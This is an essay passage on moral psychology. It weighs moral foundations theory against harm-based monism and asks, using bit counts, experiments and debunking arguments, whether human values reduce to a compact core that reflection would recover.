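Moral foundations theorists think liberals and conservatives differ in the core itself. Haidt and Graham (2007), in *When morality opposes justice*, proposed as a first approximation that liberals value virtues based on care and fairness, while conservatives value virtues based on all five foundations. Justice would then make up half of the moral world for liberals but only a fifth for conservatives. They thought this was why liberals often struggle to understand people who don't rally to the cause of social justice. Liberals don't recognise those people's appeals to loyalty or purity as moral.

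Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek tested the idea in four studies, reported in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009). They asked people how relevant various concerns were to right and wrong, had them judge moral statements, asked what it would take for them to do something taboo, and counted words in sermons related to each foundation. Liberals consistently endorsed and used care and fairness more than the other three foundations, while conservatives relied on all five more equally.

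*Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* describes this as the most widely replicated part of the theory's work on moral disagreement. It also appears among the 375 respondents in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*. The table shows the respondents' average scores.

| Group | Care and fairness | Loyalty, authority and purity |
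|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Moderates | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Conservatives | 3.2 | 2.9 |

The researchers suggest that a score above about 2.5 could count as accepting a foundation. By that standard, conservatives and moderates accept the binding foundations and liberals reject them. But even conservatives score highest on care and fairness, so the results also fit the view that harm matters a lot to everyone.

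The foundations do less well at explaining why people feel strongly about particular issues. In *Values in Context*, Teas, Hanson and colleagues ran five studies with 3,327 people on four issues. They measured how relevant people found each foundation and how far people saw their position on an issue as a matter of morality. The link between the two sometimes differed between liberals and conservatives, but the differences were not consistent across issues. A theorist who starts with five foundations must therefore also add something about each issue.

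### One template for both sides

Schein and Gray think liberals and conservatives both judge by harm and differ only in where they see it. In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a 2015 blog post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they write that one simple question explains moral disagreement: "What do liberals and conservatives see as harmful?" Their example is same-sex marriage. A liberal thinks of the suffering of couples who can't marry, while a conservative who believes in hell may think of the suffering of those who do.

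They also argue that researchers made conservatives look more concerned about purity by asking about sex and religion. Questions about organic food and vaccines might have made liberals look more concerned. This is a reasonable criticism of the claim that liberals have little interest in purity, but it doesn't help monism much, because if liberals care about purity too, pluralists can cite them as well as conservatives.

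The main evidence came from seven studies that Schein and Gray published in 2015. In one, participants rated the immorality of acts that were harmful, unfair, disobedient, disloyal or impure. Schein and Gray found statistically significant differences between liberals and conservatives in only 12% of their analyses, and those differences were small.

Haidt, Graham and Peter Ditto replied on the SPSP blog that these tests were far too easy to pass. The samples ranged from 79 to 111 people. A study with 50 people in each of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the groups differ by more than half a standard deviation. Studies this small would often miss real but moderate political differences, so finding none is weak evidence that the two sides think alike.

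Schein and Gray also counted everyone who wasn't a liberal, including moderates, as conservative. Haidt and his co-authors point out that people who choose the middle of a political scale include libertarians and people with no interest in politics. This grouping does blur the comparison, but perhaps not by much. In the sample of 375, combining moderates with conservatives would lower the conservatives' average on the binding foundations only from 2.9 to 2.8, still a full point above the liberals' average. The small samples are probably a more serious problem.

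Haidt and his co-authors complain that these studies, too, test the weak claim that harm is central to morality rather than the advertised claim that all morality is harm. They add that fairness repeatedly emerged in the studies as an important concern that didn't reduce to harm. The weak claim requires a longer theory, because the theorist has to describe the other concerns as well as harm, and how much each one counts.

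Their remaining objection applies even to the strong claim. If liberals and conservatives both condemn whatever they see as harmful, they still see harm in different places, and dyadic morality does not explain why.

### Who is vulnerable?

Womick and colleagues answered in 2026 with a theory of where people see harm. They think liberals and conservatives make different *assumptions of vulnerability*, or beliefs about who is especially easy to harm or mistreat. Their twelve studies had more than 6,000 participants in all and focused on four clusters of possible victims: the environment, the "othered" (such as immigrants), the powerful (such as police officers) and the divine (such as the Bible).

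Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, describes the main studies. In one, 932 people rated the vulnerability of three targets in each cluster. Liberals gave higher ratings to the environment and the othered, while conservatives gave higher ratings to the powerful and the divine. The same pattern appeared among 1,832 religious Americans, though they rated the divine as more vulnerable overall. When 920 people answered twice, a week apart, their ratings were highly stable.

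Womick told Dolan that people on the far left and the far right put the clusters in much the same order of vulnerability, with immigrants and transgender people above police officers and chief executives. They disagree about how far apart the clusters are. The University at Buffalo's announcement of the research therefore goes too far in stating that conservatives see all these groups as equally vulnerable. If the shared order holds generally, a theorist could state it once and add one number per person for how widely they spread the clusters. Religious people might need a second number for the divine.

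Another study compared how well these assumptions and moral foundations predicted 484 people's positions on eight political issues, including transgender rights and health insurance. The assumptions improved the predictions even after the researchers accounted for the foundations. The assumptions were a much stronger predictor than the foundations on issues involving the environment or marginalised groups. Womick and colleagues summarise their results as "usually better than moral foundations".

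This comparison probably favours vulnerability, because some of the vulnerability questions are so close to the issues they are used to predict. Someone who says that transgender people are especially vulnerable has nearly stated a position on transgender rights, which isn't true of someone who says that loyalty matters. The researchers dealt with part of this problem by giving 403 people only abstract definitions of the four clusters, and the political differences remained. A fairer comparison would predict people's positions from those abstract ratings rather than from ratings of specific groups.

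The best evidence that vulnerability affects judgment is an experiment in which 506 people read about a wealthy executive who refused to give money to a homeless person. Those who first wrote about how the executive might be vulnerable to harm judged the refusal less immoral, while those who wrote about the homeless person's vulnerability judged it more immoral. Beliefs about vulnerability seem to change moral judgments, not just accompany them, although writing about someone's troubles may also produce sympathy. But pluralists include care among the moral foundations, so they would expect this result too.

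Four ratings on a five-point scale take only about ten bits to record, but they don't seem to be enough to predict what a person would condemn. Early studies in the project found that conservatives see fetuses as especially vulnerable, and another study asked about the American flag. Neither fetuses nor the flag fits neatly into the four clusters, which the researchers call a starting point. They also plan to study whom people see as especially likely to *do* harm, which would add another set of ratings.

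These ratings also don't explain why one person sees the police as vulnerable and another doesn't, and Haidt and his co-authors raised the same kind of question about harm. Like a group's norms, assumptions about who is vulnerable add to the description length of human values, even if a psychologist can measure them.

### A count in bits

Suppose someone has judged 1,000 acts and called half of them wrong. A theory that only stores these verdicts takes about 1,000 bits, one for each act. A theory with principles is useful if its principles, settings and exceptions together take fewer bits.

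Suppose that it takes 50 bits to state a principle, and that any theory needs another 60 bits for settings, such as how vulnerable each kind of victim is. A theory with one principle gives the wrong verdict on 40 acts, compared with 15 for a theory with five. Specifying each exception takes 10 bits, which is enough to pick out one act from 1,000.

| | One principle | Five principles |
|---|---|---|
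| Principles | 50 | 250 |
| Settings | 60 | 60 |
| Exceptions | 40 × 10 = 400 | 15 × 10 = 150 |
| Total | 510 | 460 |

Having fewer principles doesn't necessarily make a theory shorter. Both theories are about half as long as the list of verdicts, but the one with five principles is shorter because its four extra principles add 200 bits and remove 25 exceptions that would take up 250.

The result depends on how the exceptions are listed. Their order doesn't matter, and a code that uses this fact needs only about 238 bits for the 40 exceptions and 109 for the 15. The totals are then 348 bits for the single principle and 419 for the five, so the single principle gives the shorter description. This advantage disappears if the theories have to cover more acts, because the exceptions accumulate while the principles are stated only once. If each theory's error rate stays the same, the five principles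 give the shorter description again after about 1,500 acts, even with the better code. So the number of principles matters less than how often each theory is wrong and how many acts it has to cover.

The least realistic figure is the length of a principle, 50 bits. That is about six characters of plain text, too few to write "harmful". A principle can be that short only if it refers to a concept the reader already has. For a reader without the concept of harm, the theorist would also have to explain what pain is, which things can feel it and what counts as causing it.

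Mathematicians have a partial answer to this problem. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest descriptions of a thing differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the thing is. But that many bits could be enough to encode the whole concept of harm. Much of this background cancels out when a monist and a pluralist compare theories, because both need it, but not when someone asks whether human values are simple.

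### What a few dimensions leave out

Recent research suggests that the foundations miss a good deal of everyday morality. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* sorted dilemmas from online posts into types, then used a dictionary of moral words to measure how much each post referred to each foundation. Dilemmas about unfair shares correlated with the fairness foundation at .29, and those about allowing harm with the harm foundation at .17. But dilemmas about misrepresentation, invasions of privacy and neglected relationships correlated below .1 with every foundation.

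The researchers conclude that everyday moral experience doesn't reduce to the foundations. That may well be true, but the dictionary is a crude measure. Someone can describe a betrayal in detail without using a word like "loyal", and even the correlations the researchers expected were small.

Language models provide another way to look for a small number of moral dimensions. A model converts each passage of text into a long list of numbers, or a point in a space, and researchers can look for directions in that space that correspond to care, loyalty and so on. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) did this with the OLMo family of models and found a distinct direction for each foundation. The directions also had a component in common, which the researchers call moral salience. They found no sign that the foundations divide into individualizing and binding groups.

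The result falls between monism and pluralism, as does much of the evidence from people. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises that evidence as showing several correlated dimensions. In brain scans, different moral concerns activate overlapping areas, but researchers can still tell the patterns apart.

Harm also predicts condemnation in language models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) had models rate stories about harm, unfairness and impurity, and stories rated as more harmful were also rated as more wrong and more deserving of punishment. But the harm score included negative consequences in general, and a model, like a person, may rate a bad act highly on every negative scale. These models also learned from human writing, so their answers may reflect how people talk about morality more than how they judge.

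The models are more useful as an illustration of description length. Five directions are easy to write down, but they work only because the rest of the network, often with billions of learned numbers, has already converted the words into positions. The purity direction doesn't specify which acts are impure. Most of the network deals with grammar and facts rather than values, so its size greatly exaggerates how much information the moral part needs. But counting only the five directions would leave out nearly everything that makes them work.

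In *What Are the Irreducible Basic Elements of Morality*, Beal argues that neither one value nor several can adequately explain the breadth of the moral domain, and that psychologists also need to look at "ontological frames", roughly, ways of understanding what kind of thing one is dealing with. For example, two people may both value protecting human beings and still disagree about abortion because only one of them regards a fetus as a human being in the relevant sense. Adding more values to a theory wouldn't capture that disagreement.

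Beal is right that a list of values omits people's frames, and assumptions of vulnerability may partly measure them. Someone who thinks the Bible can be harmed presumably sees it as more than paper and ink. But frames also contain information, so attributing disagreement to people's frames rather than their values makes the theory more accurate but not necessarily shorter.

### Deriving values from other values

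Some of what looks like extra information may follow from things a theorist already knows. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that human values look irreducibly complex only because people list them separately and ignore how they are connected. People's behaviour reveals only a small part of what they value, so an AI system trying to learn their values has to predict the rest. He calls this the *value generalization problem*.

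People solve this problem for each other all the time. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He can infer this without having seen the cousin run away from one, because he assumes that the cousin values health and knows that scorpions threaten it.

More generally, he says, the value of an outcome is whatever value it has in itself plus the difference it makes to other things the person values:

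V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the outcome's intrinsic value. Impact(o, x) is how much better the person expects things to be with respect to x if o happens than if it doesn't. In his example, Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid flu. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to her, not having it is worth 0, and she thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. Her expected loss from flu falls from 20 to 5, so the vaccination is worth 15 to her. If the injection itself is worth −2, the total is 13. If she were already immune, the vaccination would be worth −2, and she wouldn't want it.

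A theorist who knows how much Miriam dislikes flu, and what she believes about vaccines, therefore doesn't need to list her attitude to vaccination separately. The same goes for countless other values, including values about events that have never happened, such as new kinds of catastrophe. So the enormous number of different things people want is not a good argument that human values are complex.

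It doesn't show how many intrinsic values are left. De Font-Reaulx says neuroscientists have found a common currency of subjective value in the brain, but a common currency doesn't mean people want only one thing. Money lets a shopper compare bread with books, but the shopper may still want both for their own sake. People also seem to value the things on Frankena's list for their own sake, and the formula needs an r for each of them.

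The formula also needs a person's beliefs, and whether these count as additions to the core depends on what they are about. An AI system that has to act in the world must learn how vaccines work anyway, so it seems wrong to count that information as part of Miriam's values. But the system could not infer from any amount of medical knowledge that the Brahmans believe eating chicken after a funeral condemns a father's soul to suffer, so it has to learn their particular beliefs to predict their judgment.

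In these terms, dyadic morality attributes political disagreement mainly to beliefs. Liberals and conservatives both dislike suffering, but they disagree about what causes it and who can suffer. Moral foundations theory attributes at least part of the disagreement to r, because it holds that conservatives value loyalty and purity more for their own sake. If most political disagreement comes from beliefs, one set of intrinsic values might be enough for both sides, and the theorist would mostly need to add differences in belief. The view Macron's cousin takes of scorpions is easy to predict because almost everyone shares the relevant value and belief. Nobody could predict the cousin's view of private flag burning nearly as confidently.

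### What the genome can hold

Another argument for a compact core starts from genetics. The human genome's three billion or so base pairs can store roughly six billion bits, too few to specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Genes can easily link a reward to sugar on the tongue, because the signal arrives along much the same nerves in everyone. But each person learns concepts such as equality and betrayal through experience, and different brains may store them differently, so genes can't easily attach a reward to them. On this argument, people inherit only a few simple drives, and their other values must come from those.

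The genome's limited storage still leaves room for many drives. One thousandth of the genome could hold six million bits, about as much as a long novel. Genes can also do more than reward simple sensations. The young monkeys that learned to fear snakes but not flowers had inherited a readiness to learn about one kind of thing, and moral foundations theorists think people come to care about loyalty in the same way. Genes can't easily attach rewards to learned concepts, which is a better reason to expect simple drives, but it doesn't establish how many there are.

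Even if people inherit only a few drives, their values could still be complicated, because what a brain ends up valuing also depends on years of experience. Much of a language model's training consists of predicting the next word, which is a simple goal, but the result is a network with billions of learned numbers because the text it learns from is so varied. Similarly, children with identical drives could grow up to condemn different foods, honour different gods and see different groups as vulnerable.

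Learning pushes somewhat toward simplicity. A brain that memorised every experience separately would cope badly with new situations, so brains have to find patterns, and a person's values are probably much simpler than everything that shaped them. But this is true of any effective learner, whatever its genes specify.

With no limit on computing time, a description could be shorter still, because Kolmogorov complexity measures only the length of a program, not how long it runs. If the universe began in a simple state and follows simple, deterministic laws, a short program could in principle simulate all of history, and the description would then only need to add where in the simulation to find human beings. By that measure human values might be simple, but so would the contents of every library, and nobody could use the program to work out whether a particular act is wrong. A compact core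 is useful only if people can derive actual judgments from it with a realistic amount of computation, and they can do so in large part because of what they have learned from their culture.

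## Do people drop purity, loyalty and authority when they think harder?

People can also reject what their culture has taught them. If reflection reduced morality to care and fairness, people who thought harder should begin to care less about purity, loyalty and authority, and an experiment might detect the start of that change. Several early studies seemed to find it, but most of the larger studies that followed did not.

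### Does loyalty take effort?

The first experiments made it harder for people to think, and were relevant to two theories of why liberals and conservatives differ. Haidt and Selin Kesebir had argued that everyone has all five foundations, and that liberals suppress loyalty, authority and purity. John Jost and his colleagues had argued that everyone starts with care and fairness, and that conservatives build up the other three because they dislike change and equality. If suppressing or building up a foundation takes mental effort, distracting people should make liberals answer more like conservatives under the first theory, and conservatives answer more like liberals under the second.

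Wright and Baril (2011), in *The role of cognitive resources in determining our moral intuitions*, found that conservatives who were distracted valued loyalty, authority and purity less than conservatives who could concentrate.

This looks like evidence that care and fairness are the core of morality, but it would also count against the view that reflection removes the other values. If conservatives have to think in order to value loyalty, more thinking should make them value it more. "Core" could mean what people value when they can't think or what they would value after thinking for a long time, and the two may be quite different.

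The result has not held up well. Graham and colleagues mention two studies that failed to replicate it. In 2015, Van Berkel and colleagues found that people distracted by a second task valued care and authority more, and the other foundations about the same. Yilmaz and Saribay (2017), in *Activating analytic thinking enhances the value given to individualizing moral foundations*, suspect a problem with the questionnaire. People who can't concentrate tend to agree with whatever they read, which raises their scores. This could explain why scores rose in Van Berkel's study, but not why conservatives' scores fell in Wright and Baril's.

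Yılmaz, İşler and Doğruyol (2021), in *Are We at All Liberal at Heart?*, ran a much stronger test, with 3,275 people across two preregistered experiments, whose plans were recorded before data collection. They found strong evidence that answering under time pressure had no effect on people's moral foundations. This counts against both theories, at least if the effort is supposed to happen while people fill in a questionnaire. Time pressure may not change the answers of people who made up their minds about loyalty years ago, because they can report their conclusion in a couple of seconds.

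Some evidence from outside the laboratory seems to favour Haidt and Kesebir. Van de Vyver and colleagues compared representative samples taken six weeks before and a month after the London bombings of July 2005. Loyalty had become stronger and fairness weaker, and liberals had changed more than conservatives. Yilmaz and Saribay suggest that terrorist attacks push people towards intuitive thinking, since thoughts of death use up attention. But an attack also gives people reasons to value loyalty, so liberals may have changed their minds without thinking any less.

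### Thinking in the abstract

Jaime Napier and Jamie Luguri tried to change how people think instead of how much. *Abstract thinking increases focus on harm and fairness* (Dolan, 2014) describes their experiment. People did a task meant to put them in either an abstract or a concrete frame of mind, then filled in a short version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Those in the abstract frame valued care and fairness more and the binding foundations less. The difference between conditions was the same size for liberals and conservatives, so abstract thinking made conservatives look more like liberals.

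Napier and Luguri concluded that justice and welfare are the "gist" of moral values, based on the theory that abstract thinking draws attention to whatever stays the same across situations, while concrete thinking also takes in secondary details. Of the early findings, this one comes closest to showing that reflection narrows people's moral values, because abstract thinking strengthened support for justice and welfare and weakened support for loyalty, authority and purity.

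However, there was no neutral group, so concrete thinking may have made people value loyalty more while abstract thinking had no effect. Abstract thinking also isn't necessarily careful. For example, a person can hold the abstract principle "My country, right or wrong" without ever having examined it.

A later test also failed to find the effect. *Does an Abstract Mind-Set Increase the Internal Consistency of Moral Attitudes*, published in 2020, reports two preregistered studies with 694 people in the United States and Turkey. An abstract frame of mind didn't reliably strengthen care and fairness or weaken the binding foundations, and it didn't make people's moral convictions more consistent with one another.

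### Ten minutes of training

Yilmaz and Saribay tested careful thinking more directly. Their first experiment used three puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Of 396 adults in Turkey, half did the puzzles before the moral questionnaire and half did them afterwards.

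In the second experiment, 52 students at Boğaziçi University had about ten minutes of training. They tried six reasoning problems, and after each one they read why the tempting answer was wrong. Another 51 students did the same problems without the explanations. The table shows each group's average scores on a six-point scale and the difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations (*d*).

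| Experiment | Foundations | Prompted to think | Control | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (396 adults) | Care and fairness | 3.94 | 3.70 | 0.33 |
| 1 | Loyalty, authority and purity | 3.31 | 3.29 | 0.02 |
| 2 (103 students) | Care and fairness | 4.78 | 4.46 | 0.51 |
| 2 | Loyalty, authority and purity | 3.19 | 3.13 | 0.08 |

In both experiments, people who had been prompted to think valued care and fairness more, whatever their politics. Yilmaz and Saribay had also predicted that these people would value the binding foundations less, but this did not happen. The first experiment was large enough to make a fall of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation unlikely, but the second was too small to rule out a fall of nearly a third.

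If these results are right, a little careful thought changes the balance between the foundations without removing any of them. Someone who comes to care more about suffering, and still cares just as much about loyalty, has not moved towards a shorter list of values. Yilmaz and Saribay say that their findings don't make the binding foundations any less moral. They argue only that care and fairness are a better place for political opponents to look for agreement.

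There are also reasons to doubt the rise in care and fairness. Before these experiments, Yilmaz and Saribay had tried two standard ways of prompting analytic thought, and neither worked. They did check the new method on 141 other people, who solved an average of 1.41 out of three further reasoning problems if they had done the puzzles first and 0.90 if they hadn't. But the control group in the second experiment also did the puzzles before the questionnaire, which was supposed to make people think analytically in the first experiment. Students who had just read six explanations of why the tempting answer is wrong might also have tried to answer the questionnaire as a thoughtful person would, and they may believe that thoughtful people care about fairness.

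Two other findings suggest that the kind of thinking matters at least as much as the amount. *Market Mindset Reduces Endorsement of Individualizing Moral Foundations, but Not in Liberals* reports experiments in which a "market mindset", a focus on ratios and rates, made people other than liberals value care and fairness less. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, describes research in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms, but not to consequences. A norm against killing isn't a purity norm, so this doesn't show that reflection protects purity, but it is some evidence against the idea that reflection always weakens rules in favour of counting harms.

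### Two minutes with a good argument

Idealized reflection includes hearing good arguments as well as thinking for longer. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene (2012) varied both, using the incest story about Julie and Mark. Their 142 participants, recruited at Harvard, read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. The strong argument was that people are averse to incest because it can produce unhealthy children, a danger that contraception removes. The weak one was that more love between siblings is good. Some participants answered at once, while others first had two minutes to think.

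The strength of the argument affected the judgments of people who had time to think, but not of those who answered at once. The effect was small, with the combination of argument strength and time accounting for about 4% of the variation in judgments (partial η² = .04). Still, it suggested that reasoning could begin to weaken a taboo within minutes.

Herec, Sýkora and colleagues at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic then repeated the experiment with 347 students, in *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*. The students gave ratings from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Those who answered at once gave an average rating of 2.37 after the weak argument and 2.52 after the strong one. Those who had two minutes to think gave averages of 2.23 and 2.37. Acceptance was about 0.15 points higher after the strong argument whether or not students had time to think,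 and even that difference could easily be due to chance.

A second replication, with 717 students, found that the strong argument had a very small effect, but again time to think didn't increase it. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports both replications and has the same title as the original paper. It concludes that the original effect either doesn't exist or depends on the setting or the people.

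Herec and colleagues suggest that the Czech students were less liberal than the Harvard sample, since they condemned the siblings much more. Strong opinions are hard to shift, and about a third of the students gave the lowest possible rating, which a weak argument couldn't lower further, though a strong one had plenty of room to raise it. The students also answered on their phones in lecture halls, so worry about a neighbour seeing them approve of incest might have affected their answers.

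Even the original result would not have distinguished monism from pluralism. The strong argument removes a harm, so a monist would expect it to work. A pluralist could say that it persuaded people to discount revulsion that was never based on harm. To find out which is right, researchers could compare the strong argument with one that does not address the harm and challenges the idea of purity directly.

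### People who reflect out of habit

Researchers also compare people who tend to check their first answers with people who don't. They call this tendency *analytic cognitive style* and often measure it with puzzles like the bat and ball. Yilmaz and Saribay cite a 2014 study by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues in which more analytic people were less likely to condemn disgusting acts and valued the binding foundations less. People may have had this habit for decades, so in one respect studying it comes closer to studying long reflection than an experiment with puzzles does.

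*Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?* (Royzman, Landy and Goodwin, 2014) found that, in a sample of American adults, people who did better on the reflection test were less ready to moralize acts such as sibling incest. Politics, education, age, gender and sensitivity to gut feelings did not fully account for the difference. So the correlation between analytic thinking and moral values probably isn't just a result of education or politics, though statistical controls only remove the influence of what researchers have measured, and a single question measures politics crudely.

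Reynolds et al. (2020), in *Bound Together for God and Country*, propose that people who seldom question their intuitions endorse the binding foundations, and that this endorsement makes them more religious and conservative. If so, holding politics constant would also hide part of the real effect of reflection.

Culture also matters. In Yilmaz and Saribay's first experiment, among people who did the puzzles last, puzzle scores were unrelated to any of the five foundations. *The link between intuitive thinking and social conservatism* compares many countries and finds that analytic people are less socially conservative in WEIRD societies, but that the link is negligible elsewhere. If careful thinking by itself led people away from tradition, it should do so in Turkey as well as in the United States. Perhaps analytic people are better at absorbing the arguments around them, and in some countries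 the arguments that educated people hear favour individual rights.

### Fewer values, or milder judgments?

In *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant*, Gouiran and Cova (2024) suggest that reflective people are more lenient about wrongdoing in general. This explanation would be worse for the idea of a core. To test it, they wrote stories about minor but clear wrongs, with no competing considerations that a subtle thinker might notice. In two studies, with 455 and 428 people, those with a more reflective thinking style judged the wrongs less harshly.

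If they are right, a reflective person's tolerance of incest may have little to do with purity. The same person might also be more tolerant of rudeness or small thefts. Earlier research that Gouiran and Cova review supports this. More reflective people judged accidental harm less harshly and were less likely to condemn someone for failing to give up a fortune to help others, which is clearly a matter of care. PsyPost's *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations* reports a similar pattern for intelligence in two large samples, although verbal ability was linked especially to lower concern for purity.

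In sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save several, reflective people are more likely to say yes. They seem to have relaxed a prohibition without adopting the simpler principle of minimising harm in its place. Someone who had adopted that principle should think the sacrifice is required, but in two studies from 2015 that Gouiran and Cova describe, scores on the reflection test correlated at −.03 and −.13 with that view. Scores correlated at .17 and .29 with the view that the sacrifice is permissible but optional.

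Leniency is probably only part of the reason, since it doesn't obviously explain why Pennycook's analytic participants cared less about loyalty, authority and purity in particular. To test this, one would need to measure concern for care, fairness and the binding foundations in the same people, and check whether reflection goes with a bigger drop for the binding foundations than for care and fairness after controlling for general leniency.

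These people also may not be reflecting at the moment they judge. Gouiran and Cova cite research by Ward and King in which people who scored higher on the reflection test were more accepting of harmless violations, such as having sex with a dead chicken, even when they had to answer quickly. If the difference appears before people have time to deliberate, it may come from values the high scorers already held, which they may or may not have formed through reflection.

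### Does practice help?

Attempts to make people reflect have not had much effect on other philosophical judgments either. Across 68 studies with 14,003 people, encouraging or hindering careful thought moved judgments about sacrificial dilemmas by an average of 0.06 standard deviations in the predicted direction, which was not statistically significant. *On Second Thought* (Kneer, Colaço, Alexander and Machery, 2021) tested the common objection that surveys of ordinary people's intuitions are worthless because the participants haven't thought carefully. In five studies with more than 1,800 people, those prompted to reflect on philosophical cases gave much the same answers as the other participants.

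These cases weren't about purity or loyalty, so the results are only indirect evidence. They do suggest that brief reflection normally doesn't change people's minds, so its failure to do so in studies of moral foundations needn't show anything special about the binding foundations. Another possibility is that the prompts don't work. Gouiran and Cova note that several standard methods may not increase reflection.

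Professional philosophers have had far more practice, and Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether it makes their judgments more stable. In a 2015 study, they gave philosophers and other academics dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, in different orders, and a choice between medical programmes described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. The order and wording affected the philosophers at least as much as the other academics, though neither should matter to someone who has worked out a view. Making participants pause and encouraging them to consider other versions of the case didn't reduce these effects, and neither did expertise on the issue.

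This result is troubling for anyone who hopes that reflection will lead people to a single core, because it suggests that even trained thinkers can reach different judgments depending on what they consider first. But it tests consistency on a few cases, not which values philosophers hold. A philosopher could be easily swayed about trolley cases and still have concluded, after years of argument, that purity doesn't matter. A survey showing that many philosophers hold this view would also be weak evidence that reflection led them to it, since people who already doubt tradition may be more likely to take up philosophy.

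The longest period of thought in any of the experiments on purity, loyalty and authority was about ten minutes, most of it spent on arithmetic and probability. Solving a puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball is unlikely to make a devout person give up a belief in sacred things. People who do abandon such values often describe a process that took years and involved new friends, new information and considerable distress. A better experiment might randomly assign some students to a year-long course on the strongest arguments for and against loyalty, authority and purity, and others to a course on something else, then measure both groups' values again a few years later. The course on values would need to include their best defenders, because a course taught only by critics would test persuasion more than reflection.

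## Would idealized reflection recover the psychological core?

No study, however long, could put people through idealized reflection, because nobody has unlimited time and complete information. Anyone who thinks it would lead people back to a simple core has to argue for this, and the argument needs roughly four steps:

1. People's moral judgments come from a compact core, such as a readiness to condemn perceived harm.
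2. Whatever else affects their judgments is error or accident.
3. Idealized reflection removes error and accident.
4. So idealized reflection leaves the core.

The evidence that human values have a single psychological core is mixed. Even if they do have one, it doesn't follow that idealized reflection would recover it, unless the core is itself free of error and accident. If it isn't, people who reflected on their values might discard the core too.

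In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) come close to making this argument about values in general. They were looking for a goal that people could safely give to a very powerful AI, and they concluded that human values, as the brain encodes them, are complex and hard to specify. But they thought reflection might simplify those values by replacing accidents of evolution and culture with more considered values. For example, someone who could choose their preferences might not keep wanting ice cream.

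They also suggested where a core might be. One of the brain's valuation systems repeats actions that worked before, even in situations that are barely similar, while another works out which actions will get the results a person wants. If people would endorse only the preferences of the system that plans ahead, each person might have a consistent set of values that habit obscures. But consistent values needn't be simple. Someone could rank a thousand possible holidays consistently without any short rule behind the ranking. Muehlhauser and Helm present simpler values only as a possibility and leave open whether reflection would lead each person to a unique set.

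### Explaining an intuition away

A philosopher can try to show that some moral judgments are mistaken by explaining where they come from. Peter Singer does this in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) for a pair of dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Most people think it is right to throw a switch that diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Most also think it is wrong to push a very large stranger off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley.

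Some philosophers explained the difference by saying that pushing the stranger uses him merely as a means. But suppose the side track loops back towards the five people, and the trolley will stop only because it hits the stranger lying on the loop. Diverting the trolley now uses him as a means too, yet most people still approve.

The psychologist Joshua Greene looked for the cause of these reactions rather than a justification. He proposed that the thought of pushing someone to his death produces a strong negative emotion, and that people fall back on an obvious principle, "minimize harm", when they think about throwing a switch because that thought doesn't produce the same emotion. When he scanned people's brains, areas associated with emotion were more active during dilemmas about this kind of personal violence. The minority who approved of the violence also took longer to answer, as if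 they had to overrule their first reaction.

Singer, who calls these results preliminary, adds an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, people could only kill each other at close range, so humans evolved a strong reaction against doing that. Killing with a railway switch has only been possible for the last century or two, which is too recent for a similar reaction to have evolved. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago, so he sees no point in looking for a principle that justifies the different reactions.

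He doesn't want to discard every intuition, though. He thinks the belief that five deaths are worse than one may be a "rational intuition", like the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's principle that each individual's good matters equally from the point of view of the universe. Evolution favoured concern for relatives and people who reciprocate, so it doesn't obviously explain concern for everyone.

This is *selective debunking*, which uses the origins of some beliefs to discredit them while sparing others. Someone could extend it to the moral foundations. If purity evolved to protect people from disease, and loyalty to hold coalitions together, perhaps neither deserves any authority today, and only concern for welfare would remain.

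Greene (2014) also argues in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* that moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism, the family of theories on which the right act is the one with the best results. He thinks people should trust conscious reasoning more than automatic emotional reactions when they face unfamiliar problems. Dale (2020) argues in *Neurons and normativity* that the idea of an unfamiliar problem is too unclear to support this conclusion. The idea is hard to apply to vaccine mandates, for example, because they are fairly recent but humans have always had to protect themselves from other people's diseases. To decide whether our reactions to mandates are trustworthy, we would need to know what experience shaped them and whether it was the right kind.

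An automatic reaction may also be better informed than it seems. Greene (2017) discusses Peter Railton's more optimistic view of moral intuition, which draws on research suggesting that intuitions can come from sophisticated learning from a great deal of information. Greene questions this optimism, but if Railton is right, someone who recoils from pushing the stranger may have learned from many cases in which people expected violence to help and it made things worse.

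Psychology can't settle this by itself, as Singer acknowledges. In *Is Deontology a Heuristic?*, Sunstein finds the research consistent with the idea that deontological thinking, which treats some acts as wrong even when they would have the best results, is a rule of thumb that generally works but sometimes fails. But he adds that the research can't rule out that deontology is right and consequentialism is wrong.

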